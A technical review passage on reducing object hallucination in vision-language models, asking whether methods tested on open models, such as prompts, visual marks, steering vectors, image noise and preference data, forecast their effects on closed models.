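The simplest of these methods is a fixed instruction. *Magnifier Prompt* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) puts two rules before every question. The model must observe the image carefully and answer from its content, and it must prioritize the image over its own knowledge or common sense when they conflict.

Accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions rose with the prompt for four open models and two closed ones. InstructBLIP, which the researchers tested separately, did much worse with it.

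| Percent, without → with the prompt | Accuracy | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.1 → 83.3 | 88.3 → 80.0 | 30.1 → 13.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 78.7 → 84.5 | 92.5 → 84.7 | 35.1 → 15.7 |
| Qwen-VL | 82.3 → 83.8 | 85.0 → 76.0 | 20.4 → 8.4 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 73.8 → 83.8 | 92.8 → 79.9 | 45.2 → 12.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 81.8 → 73.0 | 81.3 → 95.3 | 17.7 → 49.3 |
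| GPT-4o (closed) | 85.0 → 87.0 | 80.0 → 80.0 | 10.0 → 6.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (closed) | 81.0 → 88.0 | 76.0 → 84.0 | 14.0 → 8.0 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. On the four open models that improved, the prompt reduced both correct and incorrect "yes" answers, so the models hallucinated much less but also missed 8 to 13 more of every 100 present objects. GPT-4o missed no more than before, and Gemini missed fewer. The prompt therefore seems to have affected the closed models differently, although the accuracy gains look alike.

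That difference may not be real, because the closed models answered only 100 questions each. GPT-4o's gain is two answers and Gemini's is seven. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired results like these, looks only at questions where the model was right in one condition and wrong in the other. Suppose $b$ answers got better and $c$ got worse, with $b$ larger than $c$. If the prompt made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

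$$p = 2\sum_{i=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

Fu and colleagues give only the totals, which several splits would fit:

| Net gain | Got better | Got worse | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (GPT-4o) | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 (GPT-4o) | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 7 (Gemini) | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 7 (Gemini) | 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 7 (Gemini) | 9 | 2 | 0.065 |

GPT-4o's result is therefore no evidence that the prompt helped, even in the best case. Gemini's result is fairly good evidence if none of its answers got worse, but that evidence weakens quickly with each one that did. The open models answered the full adversarial set of 3,000 questions, so LLaVA-1.5-7B's 4.2-point gain is a net gain of about 126 correct answers, which is too large to attribute to chance regardless of how many answers improved and how many got worse.

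Another test, PhD, gives a better idea of the size of the effect on a closed model. Its questions cover objects, attributes, counts, positions and sentiment, and are asked in either a neutral or a misleading way. The prompt raised GPT-4V's average accuracy from 68.2 to 69.3 percent in the neutral mode and from 58.8 to 60.3 percent in the misleading one. LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 9.5 and 8.1 points, so the closed model's gains were less than a fifth as large. GPT-4V's gains were also uneven, and in the neutral mode its score on questions about objects, the kind used in POPE, fell slightly.

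Results also varied among the open models. Qwen-VL's accuracy in the misleading mode fell from 45.7 to 39.1 percent, and on POPE the prompt nearly tripled InstructBLIP's "yes" answers about absent objects. Fu and colleagues attribute InstructBLIP's result to its training on short instructions, which they say left it poor at following longer ones. They say they chose the other models because those follow instructions relatively well. If they're right, this ability is an effect modifier, a property of a model that changes the size or direction of a method's effect. That would also be a reason for optimism about closed models, which generally follow instructions well. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the failure, and they suggest a different one for Qwen-VL, that its developers had trained it against hallucination tests in a way that weakened its instruction-following.

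The exact wording of the prompt mattered little, at least on one model. The model scored between 82.6 and 83.4 percent on the POPE questions with four versions of the prompt, and 79.1 percent without any of them.

### Choosing a mark for each picture

Woo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Visual Prompt Engineering for Mitigating Object Hallucination*, change the picture and leave the question alone. They start with a pool of marks that includes circles, arrows, bounding boxes and central points. The pool also includes cropping and "reverse blur", which blurs everything except the chosen objects. No mark works best on every picture, so they train a small model, the router, to choose one:

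1. An object-finding model, SAM 2, locates the objects in a training picture.
2. The researchers apply each mark in turn and ask the VLM six questions, three about objects in the picture and three about absent ones.
3. They note which mark led to the most correct answers. Leaving the picture unmarked is also an option, and they discard pictures where two options tie.
4. The router learns to predict the winning mark from the picture alone.
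5. For a new picture, the router chooses a mark, and the VLM receives the marked version with the user's question.

All of this needs only the VLM's answers, so it works the same way on open and closed models. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell on all four models they tried:

| Captions with a hallucinated object (%) | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | GPT-4o (closed) | Claude 3 Sonnet (closed) |
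|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 62.8 | 53.6 | 44.9 | 38.5 |
| Random mark | 61.7 | 53.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 |
| Best single mark for the model | 56.3 | 48.5 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Mark chosen by the router | 46.3 | 41.5 | 32.0 | 31.7 |

The random mark is a sham control that alters the picture as the real method does, but without the method's choice of mark. It changed the rate by about one point at most, so the choice of mark produced nearly all of the improvement on both closed and open models.

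These figures also allow a test of forecasting. Suppose nobody had run the method on the closed models. The router reduced the rate by 26.3 percent of its starting value on LLaVA-1.5 and by 22.6 percent on InstructBLIP, an average of 24.4 percent. Applying that average to the closed models' starting rates gives

$$44.9 \times (1 - 0.244) = 33.9 \qquad 38.5 \times (1 - 0.244) = 29.1$$

The measured rates were 32.0 for GPT-4o and 31.7 for Claude, so the forecasts missed by 1.9 and 2.6 points. A forecast of no change would have missed by 12.9 and 6.8 points. Subtracting the open models' average fall of 14.3 points would have given 30.6 and 24.2, which is slightly closer than the original forecast for GPT-4o and much further off for Claude.

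This is the best result for transfer among the paired tests, but the conditions were favorable because the same team ran every model on the same kind of picture, with a new router for each VLM. Four models are also too few to show that proportional forecasts generally beat forecasts in points.

On both tasks, the single mark that worked best on the open models was not the best on either closed model. For captions, the best mark was a central point on both open models, reverse blur on GPT-4o and an arrow on Claude. For POPE, it was reverse blur on both open models and cropping on both closed ones. Woo and colleagues trained a separate router for each model because they found that preferences for marks "do not transfer between models". A user can do the same for any closed model that accepts pictures.

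Reverse blur and cropping hide the background, so a model will probably mention fewer objects in its captions. The results include no measure of coverage or caption length for the closed models. For LLaVA-1.5, the team had GPT-4o grade the descriptions on accuracy, detail and three other qualities. The total rose from 35.2 to 36.4 out of 50 with the router, so those captions don't seem to have become less informative. With LLaVA's best single mark, though, the total fell to 33.0 even though fewer captions contained a hallucination. Caption quality could also have fallen on GPT-4o or Claude without affecting their published scores.

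On POPE, reported accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points for every model and question type. At least one of these gains is doubtful. Claude's accuracy on adversarial questions reportedly rose from 77.1 to 78.0 percent, but the published precision and recall imply 76.9 percent if half the objects asked about were present.

### Closed models that rarely say "yes"

Woo and colleagues point out a surprising result: the closed models scored lower than two open models on POPE's random questions without any marks. GPT-4o scored 87.3 percent and Claude 79.9, compared with 89.6 for LLaVA-1.5 and 90.2 for InstructBLIP. The closed models gave very few false "yes" answers but missed many real objects, perhaps because they had trouble seeing them or were reluctant to say "yes."

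Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two. Suppose that for every question the model has some amount of evidence that the object is there, and that it answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Suppose also that the evidence follows a bell curve for present objects and another for absent ones, and that both curves have the same spread. This is the equal-variance assumption. The distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations, is then

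$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

- $H$ is the share of present objects that get a "yes", which is the same as recall.
- $F$ is the share of absent objects that get a "yes".
- $z$ converts a share into standard deviations, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1.

GPT-4o's recall was 76.3 percent and its precision 98.0 percent, which means it answered "yes" for about 1.6 percent of absent objects. So $d' = 0.72 + 2.14 = 2.86$. When half the objects are present, the best threshold is halfway between the two curves and gives an accuracy of $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi$ converts standard deviations back into a share. GPT-4o's best accuracy is therefore $\Phi(1.43)$, or about 92 percent.

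| POPE, random questions (%) | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects | Accuracy | Accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 90.7 | 11.5 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 87.1 | 6.6 | 90.2 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4o | 76.3 | 1.6 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 61.0 | 1.1 | 79.9 | 90.0 |

On this calculation, GPT-4o was the best of the four at telling present objects from absent ones, and Claude was about as good as the open models. A method that only made models more likely to say "yes" could raise GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 5 points and Claude's by up to 10, but it wouldn't raise LLaVA's. A researcher who tested such a method only on LLaVA would wrongly conclude that it couldn't raise a closed model's score.

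The higher score wouldn't mean less hallucination either, because at its best threshold GPT-4o would answer "yes" for 7.6 percent of absent objects, nearly five times as many as before.

These estimates depend on the assumption about the curves, particularly for GPT-4o, whose false "yes" rate comes from only 24 answers. If the evidence varied 25 percent more for present objects than for absent ones, GPT-4o's best accuracy would be about 91 percent instead of 92. How researchers ask the questions probably matters more. In the tests by Yin and colleagues described earlier, LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" to only 76.3 percent of present objects on the same kind of question. By the same calculation, moving its threshold would have added about 4 points to its accuracy. A model's reluctance to say "yes" therefore depends partly on the test setup, and anyone forecasting an effect should measure that reluctance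 with the prompt they intend to use.

Another prompting method may have moved a closed model's threshold in this way. In *What if...?* (Kim, Kim and Ro, 2024), the VLM lists plausible objects, attributes and relations that are not in the picture. A separate image-text model removes items that match the picture too closely or hardly at all. The VLM then answers the user's question with an instruction to avoid the remaining items. On adversarial POPE questions, accuracy rose for both closed models and three of the four open ones. It fell for the fourth open model, LLaVA-NeXT, from 86.5 to 85.6 percent.

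With the method, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 80.7 to 84.1 percent, but it also hallucinated more than twice as often, saying "yes" to 27 percent of questions about absent objects, up from 12 percent. The scores without the method are consistent with a test of 3,000 questions, but the scores with it exactly match a test of 44, in which Gemini said "yes" for 21 of 22 present objects and 6 of 22 absent ones. They would also match a multiple of 44. If Gemini answered only 44 questions with the method, the standard error is about 5.5 points, larger than the 3.4-point gain.

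Kim and colleagues' results were more consistent on MMVP, where a model must answer both questions in a pair correctly. All six models improved, but the closed models' gains were small, at 4 pairs out of 150 for Gemini and 7 for GPT-4V. Even if no pair changed from correct to incorrect, McNemar's test would give $p = 0.125$ for Gemini and $p = 0.016$ for GPT-4V.

### Misleading text, tested on 2025 models

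More recent tests use stronger models and bigger samples, and their results vary more. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, took 499 computer-generated pictures of scenes that defy common sense. They paired each one with a false sentence supporting the answer most people would expect. The baseline prompt already told models to give the image priority. They then tried three methods that any user could apply:

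- Step-by-step reasoning asks the model to compare the image and the text before answering.
- A stronger instruction tells it that the image overrides the text.
- The two-step method hides the text at first. The model describes what it sees in answer to the question, and a second request shows it that description along with the text and asks for a final answer.

The table gives accuracy with the baseline prompt and the change in points with each method.

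| | Baseline (%) | Step by step | Stronger instruction | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (closed) | 7.9 | +40.2 | +42.6 | +76.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 66.7 | −20.5 | +14.1 | +19.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | 52.3 | +12.8 | +19.0 | +27.6 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 41.7 | +13.4 | +20.6 | +38.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3 | −9.8 | +19.0 | +9.5 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 77.8 | −22.3 | −1.8 | −9.8 |

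The three open models' average results would have been a poor forecast for the closed models. With the two-step method, the open models gained an average of 12.7 points and the closed models gained 41.2, so the forecast would have been right about the direction but far too low. With step-by-step reasoning, the open models lost an average of 6.2 points while the closed models gained 10.8, so even the direction would have been wrong. Individual models varied widely around these averages. With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini lost 20 points and GPT-5.1 gained 40.

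Whether a model is open or closed explains little of this variation. The two Qwen3-VL models belong to the same family and differ mainly in their later training, yet the two-step method's effect on them differs by 48 points. Starting accuracy seems to matter more. GPT-5.1, which nearly always followed the false text, had by far the most room to improve, and the model with the highest starting accuracy was the only one the two-step method made worse.

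The effect also depended on which model wrote the false sentences. When GPT-4o rewrote Gemini 3 Flash's original sentences for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1's baseline rose from 7.9 to 68.0 percent. The two-step method still improved GPT-5.1's accuracy by 17 points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 4 points lower with the method than without. With only 100 pictures, that drop could be chance, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's earlier 20-point gain had clearly disappeared. If a method's effect on one closed model can disappear when a different model writes the test sentences, then evidence from other models can't support a claim about that closed model unless the claim specifies the kind of text.

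One comparison in the same study had the same result for all six models. Adding the second request raised accuracy over using the first description as the answer, by an average of 30.1 points for the open models and 35.4 for the closed ones. Lai and Huang also publish the counts needed for McNemar's test, which for GPT-5.1 are 185 answers that got better and 13 that got worse. But they acknowledge that some of the gain may come from turning a long description into a direct answer, which would help almost any model and has little to do with hallucination.

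The pictures were hard even without the false sentences. With no text at all, the models scored between 8.6 and 56.3 percent, and all except GPT-5.1 scored lower than they had with the false sentence. Lai and Huang built the test to be as adversarial as possible, so the gains measured on it are a poor guide to what these methods would do on ordinary photographs.

### A guided prompt for visual illusions

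*Beyond What Meets the Eye* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studies real photographs that give a false impression, such as a mug of milk that looks upside down because the milk resembles the base of the mug. Its prompt guides the model to first inspect the visual evidence, then work out how the objects relate, and finally reason about the true state of the scene.

They tried it on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and on three open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.6 points on the closed models and 2.8 on the open ones. Someone forecasting from the open models would have underestimated the benefit by a factor of more than three. The gap depends on the task:

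| Average change in accuracy (points) | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false questions | +7.9 | +7.5 |
| Open-ended questions | +9.7 | +1.1 |
| Planning an action | +11.2 | −0.3 |

On true-or-false questions, the average effect was nearly identical for open and closed models, although the effect on individual models ranged from 1.7 to 16.4 points. On planning tasks, such as working out how to put a straw in a mug, the open models gained almost nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest that the prompt's effect depends on the model's underlying perception and reasoning. This would make sense, since a model that can't work out what a scene contains won't benefit much from being told to do so carefully.

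The prompt helped the stronger, closed models more than the open ones. The usual worry about using open models as proxies is the opposite, that a method will help a strong closed model less because it has fewer errors left to fix. But the closed models differ from the open ones in size and in many other ways, and the researchers didn't try the prompt on larger open models, which might have responded like the closed ones.

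Grading may also contribute to the gap between open and closed models. Only the true-or-false questions had a fixed answer key. A version of Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the rest, and the gap appears only on those questions. In a pilot study, the grader judged over 93 percent of responses correctly, so grading errors probably don't account for the whole gap.

Fine-tuning helped the open models much more than the prompt did, with an average gain of 15.2 points across five models. The researchers could not test fine-tuning on the closed models because they had no access to the weights.

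### Does reasoning step by step help?

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, has perhaps the most contradictory results of any method tested on both open and closed models. Seth and colleagues tested it on four of the best open models in their comparison, using HALLUCINOGEN, their set of trick questions about absent objects. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.4 points for every model on all three types of question. The researchers suggest that errors have more chances to accumulate in longer answers.

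Their other results on HALLUCINOGEN were hardly better. A warning to answer "no" when the object isn't there changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points, and usually for the worse. The Magnifier Prompt, which is similar in spirit, had added 4 points to LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, so a prompt that helps on plain yes/no questions may do nothing for questions that presuppose the object. They also tested two methods that involve training, both built on LLaVA-1.5:

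| Accuracy on HALLUCINOGEN (%) | Locating the object | Describing its surroundings | Imagining the scene without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 82.2 | 59.5 | 47.3 |
| Training on human feedback (LLaVA-RLHF) | 80.4 | 60.2 | 48.1 |
| Rewriting by a trained reviser (LURE) | 69.1 | 60.1 | 55.3 |

With LURE, LLaVA-1.5 scored 13 points lower on one kind of question and 8 points higher on another. The study tested its closed model, Gemini, only without mitigation, so these results don't compare the same method on open and closed models.

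In Lai and Huang's tests, step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a great deal but clearly harmed Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas the results from the four open models suggested it would slightly harm closed models. Differences between the tasks may partly explain this. Reasoning could plausibly help a model compare an image with a suspicious sentence, but when the question is about a clock that isn't in the image, reasoning gives the model an opportunity to elaborate on the clock.

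Tests of built-in reasoning, which users switch on or turn up rather than request in the prompt, gave equally mixed results. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, setting GPT-5.5 to medium effort raised its average across the three tasks by about 7 points, about half as much as the guided prompt did. Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly worse on all three tasks with more reasoning, and lost 6 of the 107 planning tasks.

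The same method can even reduce one kind of error and increase another within one model. *HalluWorld* (2026), whose questions seem to concern written contexts rather than photographs, compares Claude models with and without extended thinking. In Claude Opus 4.6, thinking reduced perceptual errors from 3.7 to 1.7 percent but raised errors about cause and effect from 20.1 to 25.2 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The suggested explanation is that careful reading is enough to answer a perceptual question, while predicting what would happen next leaves room to invent intermediate steps.

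*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) examines how hallucinations reach the answer. The share of hallucinated objects in the models' reasoning and the share in their answers had a correlation above 0.96. Hallucinations were about five times as common in passages where the reasoning moved from one association to another. A difficult picture could cause errors in both the reasoning and the answer, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that the reasoning is the source. However, the study's attention measurements, which compare how much the answer draws on the image and on the reasoning, support the view that it is.

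Outsiders can't run the cleanest version of this comparison on the newest closed models, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 don't let users turn reasoning off. Asking either one to think step by step only adds an instruction to a model that is already reasoning. The results on open models without built-in reasoning, including all four that HALLUCINOGEN tested, show the effect of a different change, which is asking for step-by-step reasoning from a model that has none built in.

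## Which open models are informative about a closed one?

Researchers who can't run a method on a closed model have to choose open models as proxies, and they often justify the choice by saying the proxies are similar to it. A proxy can be similar in that it comes from the same developer, has a similar architecture, scores about as well, was trained on the closed model's answers, or makes the same mistakes. Outsiders can check only some of these similarities.

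| Similarity | What outsiders can know | What they have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | Who made both models, and what the company says about shared technology | Which components, data and training steps the models share |
| Similar architecture | That both turn images and text into text | The closed model's size, vision encoder and connector |
| Similar capability | Both models' scores on the same questions | Whether the scores reflect the same strengths |
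| Training on the closed model's answers | What the proxy's developer discloses | How much of the closed model's behavior the proxy picked up |
| Similar mistakes | Both models' answers | Why each model made the mistake |

Google describes its open Gemma models as built from the same research and technology as Gemini. That is a better reason to choose Gemma than availability alone, but outsiders can't tell from it whether a given Gemma model has Gemini's vision encoder or went through the same training against hallucination. Alibaba publishes the weights of some Qwen models and offers others only as a hosted service. Researchers can test the models with public weights directly, without any instructions or filters the service adds, but they can only guess how much a hosted-only model shares with an open Qwen model of the same generation.

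Sharing a broad architecture with the closed model does little to make an open model informative, because most VLMs have that architecture. *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on three such models. PAI, the attention method described earlier, reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object from 47.4 to 22.8 percent. On Qwen-VL-Chat the share rose from 39.6 to 41.6 percent, and on DeepSeek-VL-Chat it hardly changed.

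### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models share many of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

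Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. The researchers couldn't estimate the effect of architecture on HELM, where many models are proprietary and such details are often missing.

On HELM, accuracy mattered more than the company. The study's regression gives these expected rates of agreement for a closed model whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average:

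- With an equally accurate model from another company, 74 percent.
- With a model from the same company whose accuracy is one standard deviation below average, 60 percent.

A strong open model from a competitor may share more of a closed model's mistakes than a weak one from the closed model's own developer. Public information about which models are related is also incomplete. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, but the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

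Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is the observed rate of agreement and $c_{exp}$ is the rate expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose a closed model answers 90 percent of POPE's yes/no questions correctly and an open one 80 percent. Independent models would both be right on 72 percent of the questions and both wrong on 2 percent, so $c_{exp}$ is 0.74. If the two models agree on 87 percent, $\kappa$ is 0.13/0.26, or 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

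CAPA can use the probabilities a model gives each answer, but it also works with final answers alone. Someone who sees only a closed VLM's text output could therefore calculate CAPA between that VLM and each candidate proxy. This would be worth doing, because the agreement rates above don't show how often two VLMs hallucinate the same object. Kim, Garg and colleagues' data contained no images.

Some methods use a second model to check the answer, and this checker can miss mistakes that it would make itself. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake. A checker that corrects LLaVA well might therefore miss more of a closed model's errors if it shares more mistakes with that model.

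### The same mistake can respond differently to a method

Suppose two models both say that a photograph contains a fork when it doesn't, and in both the logit for "yes" is 0.5 above the logit for "no". Model A expects forks next to plates. Model B has mistaken a spoon for a fork. Contrastive decoding with $a = 1$ doubles this margin and subtracts the margin for a noised image:

| | Margin, original image | Margin, noised image | Margin after contrastive decoding |
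|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.5 | +2.0 | 2(0.5) − 2.0 = −1.0 |
| Model B | +0.5 | −0.5 | 2(0.5) + 0.5 = +1.5 |

Noise strengthens model A's expectation, so the subtraction corrects its answer to "no". In model B, noise hides the spoon that caused the mistake, so the subtraction makes the wrong answer more likely. Both models originally gave the same answer with the same probability, so comparing their ordinary answers to this question would not have revealed the difference.

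Goel and colleagues cite an argument that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, so similar mistakes can be evidence of similar mechanisms. This evidence is weak because models may also agree when a question has one especially tempting wrong answer or when the answer key is wrong. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also cites two studies in which models behaved alike even though their internal representations did not match.

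### Are internal representations converging?

Different models may all be learning to represent the world in the same way, which is one reason to expect a method to work on many of them. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether pictures that were close together in one model had captions that were close together in the other. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also reports that vision and language models converge on common meanings.

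Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with 15 million pairs instead of the original 1,024. The average number of an item's ten nearest neighbors that were the same in both models fell from about 1.4 to less than 0.1. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have only one other car to be close to, so that car is a near neighbor in both models. In a large one, the nearest neighbors might be cars in the same pose in the vision model and cars of the same make in the language model. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but not finer structure.

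This criticism only partly weakens the case for proxies, because someone using one VLM to forecast results for another needs to compare two vision encoders or two language models, and agreement between models of the same kind stayed stable as the collection grew. However, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters represented their inputs similarly but diverged in reasoning. Untrained models scored 0.86 on its similarity measure and trained ones scored 0.61, so a high score can reflect a shared design rather than anything the models have learned.

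*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures aren't enough to show that models represent the same thing, and suggests studying what the representations do in a task. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) does something like this. For each word, the researchers find the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word when added to the model's internal state. They report that a single rotation mostly aligns the vectors of different models. When they rotated a word's vector from a text-only model and added it to part of the image in a VLM, the VLM named a different object there.

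This is good evidence that two separately trained models can use related directions, but a direction from one must be rotated before it works in the other. If each model had only two internal numbers, the direction for "bench" could be (1, 0) in the first and (0, 1) in the second. Adding (1, 0) to the second model's numbers would then push it toward something else. Finding the right rotation requires the internal states of both models, so an outsider couldn't find it for a closed model.

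### Steering vectors swapped between models

Zhang, Sun and colleagues swapped steering vectors between two open VLMs. Their method, Prefill-Time Intervention (PTI), changes the keys and values stored for each token of the image and question. These are the numbers that the model uses, through attention, when it writes its answer. To make a vector for the image, they run the model on 100 photographs, once with only the objects visible and once with only the background visible, and average the difference in the stored numbers. They add this vector once, before the answer begins. A similar comparison of words gives a vector for the text.

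One study used vectors from LLaVA-1.5 in Qwen-VL-Chat and vice versa. This transfer was possible only because both models store keys and values of the same dimensions. The study left out DeepSeek-VL-Chat because its dimensions are different.

| Accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions (%) | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No method | 75.40 | 80.26 |
| Vectors from the other model | 75.53 (+0.13) | 81.47 (+1.21) |
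| The model's own vectors | 77.40 (+2.00) | 83.37 (+3.11) |

The borrowed vectors produced 7 percent of the gain from LLaVA's own vectors and 39 percent of that from Qwen's. The researchers take this as a sign that the vectors capture something partly universal. But the gain from the borrowed vectors is only about four answers out of 3,000 for LLaVA and about 36 for Qwen. Both models sampled their answers at random, so the standard error of each difference could be as large as 1 point. The comparison also lacks a random vector of the same length, which might have done as well as the borrowed ones.

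The vectors were apparently added without being rotated, which could explain why so little of the effect carried over. A company could fit a rotation for its own model, but it could just as easily compute new vectors from 100 photographs. For a forecast, it matters more that the whole procedure worked on both models when each had its own vectors. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 47.4 to 15.4 percent on LLaVA and from 39.6 to 20.6 percent on Qwen, although LLaVA's F1 score for objects also fell, from 75.3 to 72.7.

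### Image noise and filtered reasoning

Pictures and text are easier to move between models because any VLM can take them as input. *Poison as Cure* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) adds faint noise to a picture to reduce hallucination. The method chooses the noise by sending the model slightly different versions of the picture and comparing its answers. It looks for noise that brings the answer to a question closer to the model's unprompted description of the picture, and further from what the model writes about a heavily distorted copy. Random noise of the same strength did worse on all eight open models tested.

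Because this takes many requests, they also tried computing the noise on a small model and using it on a larger sibling:

| Accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions (%) | InternVL2-8B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 82.00 | 86.27 |
| Noise from a small sibling (1B or 2B) | 84.07 | 86.87 |
| The model's own noise | 84.81 | 87.30 |

Noise computed on sibling models gave 74 percent of the full gain on InternVL2 and 58 percent on Qwen2-VL. InternVL2's published precision and recall imply a starting accuracy of 82.9 percent, which would make its share about 61 percent rather than 74. Both tests transferred noise only within a model family. Siblings often have the same vision encoder, which would help the noise transfer, so noise from an open model might help less on a closed model with a different encoder. An outsider could test this by sending the noised pictures to the closed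 model, or could compute the noise on the closed model directly, since the procedure uses only the model's answers.

A method for detecting hallucinations in text shows a similar partial transfer. In *Reasoning Denoiser*, Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026) remove irrelevant and repetitive steps from a model's written reasoning, then prompt the model for its certainty in its answer. Choosing which steps to remove requires internal states, so for two open models that they treated as closed, they fed the reasoning to a proxy, Qwen3-32B, and used the proxy's states instead.

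The experiment measured how well stated certainty separated right answers from wrong ones. On four sets of questions, the proxy provided 65 to 75 percent of the improvement possible with full access to Qwen3-8B, and 55 to 71 percent for a DeepSeek model based on Llama. The proxy did only slightly better when it came from the target's family, and the two targets also differ in other ways. Outsiders couldn't take even the first step with GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI encrypts its reasoning. The experiment used no images and tested no method for preventing hallucinations.

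### Preference data written by another model

Training data is also easy to move, but it may work less well on a model that didn't write it. Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B correct its own hallucinated descriptions, and had GPT-4V correct some as well. They measured how natural each correction was for LLaVA by comparing average log-probabilities per token:

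$$M = \frac{1}{L_c}\log p(\text{correction}) - \frac{1}{L_o}\log p(\text{original})$$

$L_c$ and $L_o$ are the numbers of tokens in the correction and the original. If $M$ is −0.5, LLaVA gives a typical token in the correction about 0.61 times the probability of one in the original. For 200 descriptions, $M$ was near zero for LLaVA's own corrections and clearly negative for GPT-4V's. LLaVA was then trained on 5,200 preference pairs from each source.

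| | Captions with a hallucinated object (%) | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.4 | 32.5 |
| Trained on GPT-4V's answers | 38.4 | 31.7 |
| Trained on its own corrections | 12.2 | 12.6 |

Some of this advantage may come from LLaVA saying less. Training on its own corrections reduced its coverage on AMBER from 50.5 to 40.8 percent, and there is no coverage figure for the version trained on GPT-4V's answers. Another method that relies on GPT-4V, oDPO, reduced the AMBER rate to 25.1 percent while raising coverage to 53.4 percent. Calling the corrections LLaVA's own is also a little misleading, because two object detectors and two larger Qwen models found the errors for it to correct, and the researchers discarded corrections that kept failing this check.

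Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a dataset built for LLaVA would help a closed model as much as it helped LLaVA. The closed model's developer would probably do better to repeat the procedure with its own model's answers. Woo and colleagues' results with visual marks support a similar conclusion, since the best mark differed by model but the procedure for choosing one worked on all four.

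The experiment also shows that a proxy may gain little from training on the target's answers. After training on GPT-4V's answers, LLaVA still hallucinated in 38.4 percent of captions, compared with 29.0 percent for GPT-4V. A proxy can pick up some of a closed model's wording from those answers without acquiring its vision encoder or responding to a mitigation method in the same way.

### When two siblings disagree

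Lim and colleagues also tested their checking procedure without any training. The detectors and Qwen models identified errors in a caption, and the model that had written the caption corrected it. This is a rare case in which the same method ran on two open siblings and a closed model:

| Captions with a hallucinated object (%) | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.4 | 40.2 | 22% |
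| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.4 | 25.4 | 50% |
| GPT-4V (closed) | 29.0 | 23.9 | 18% |

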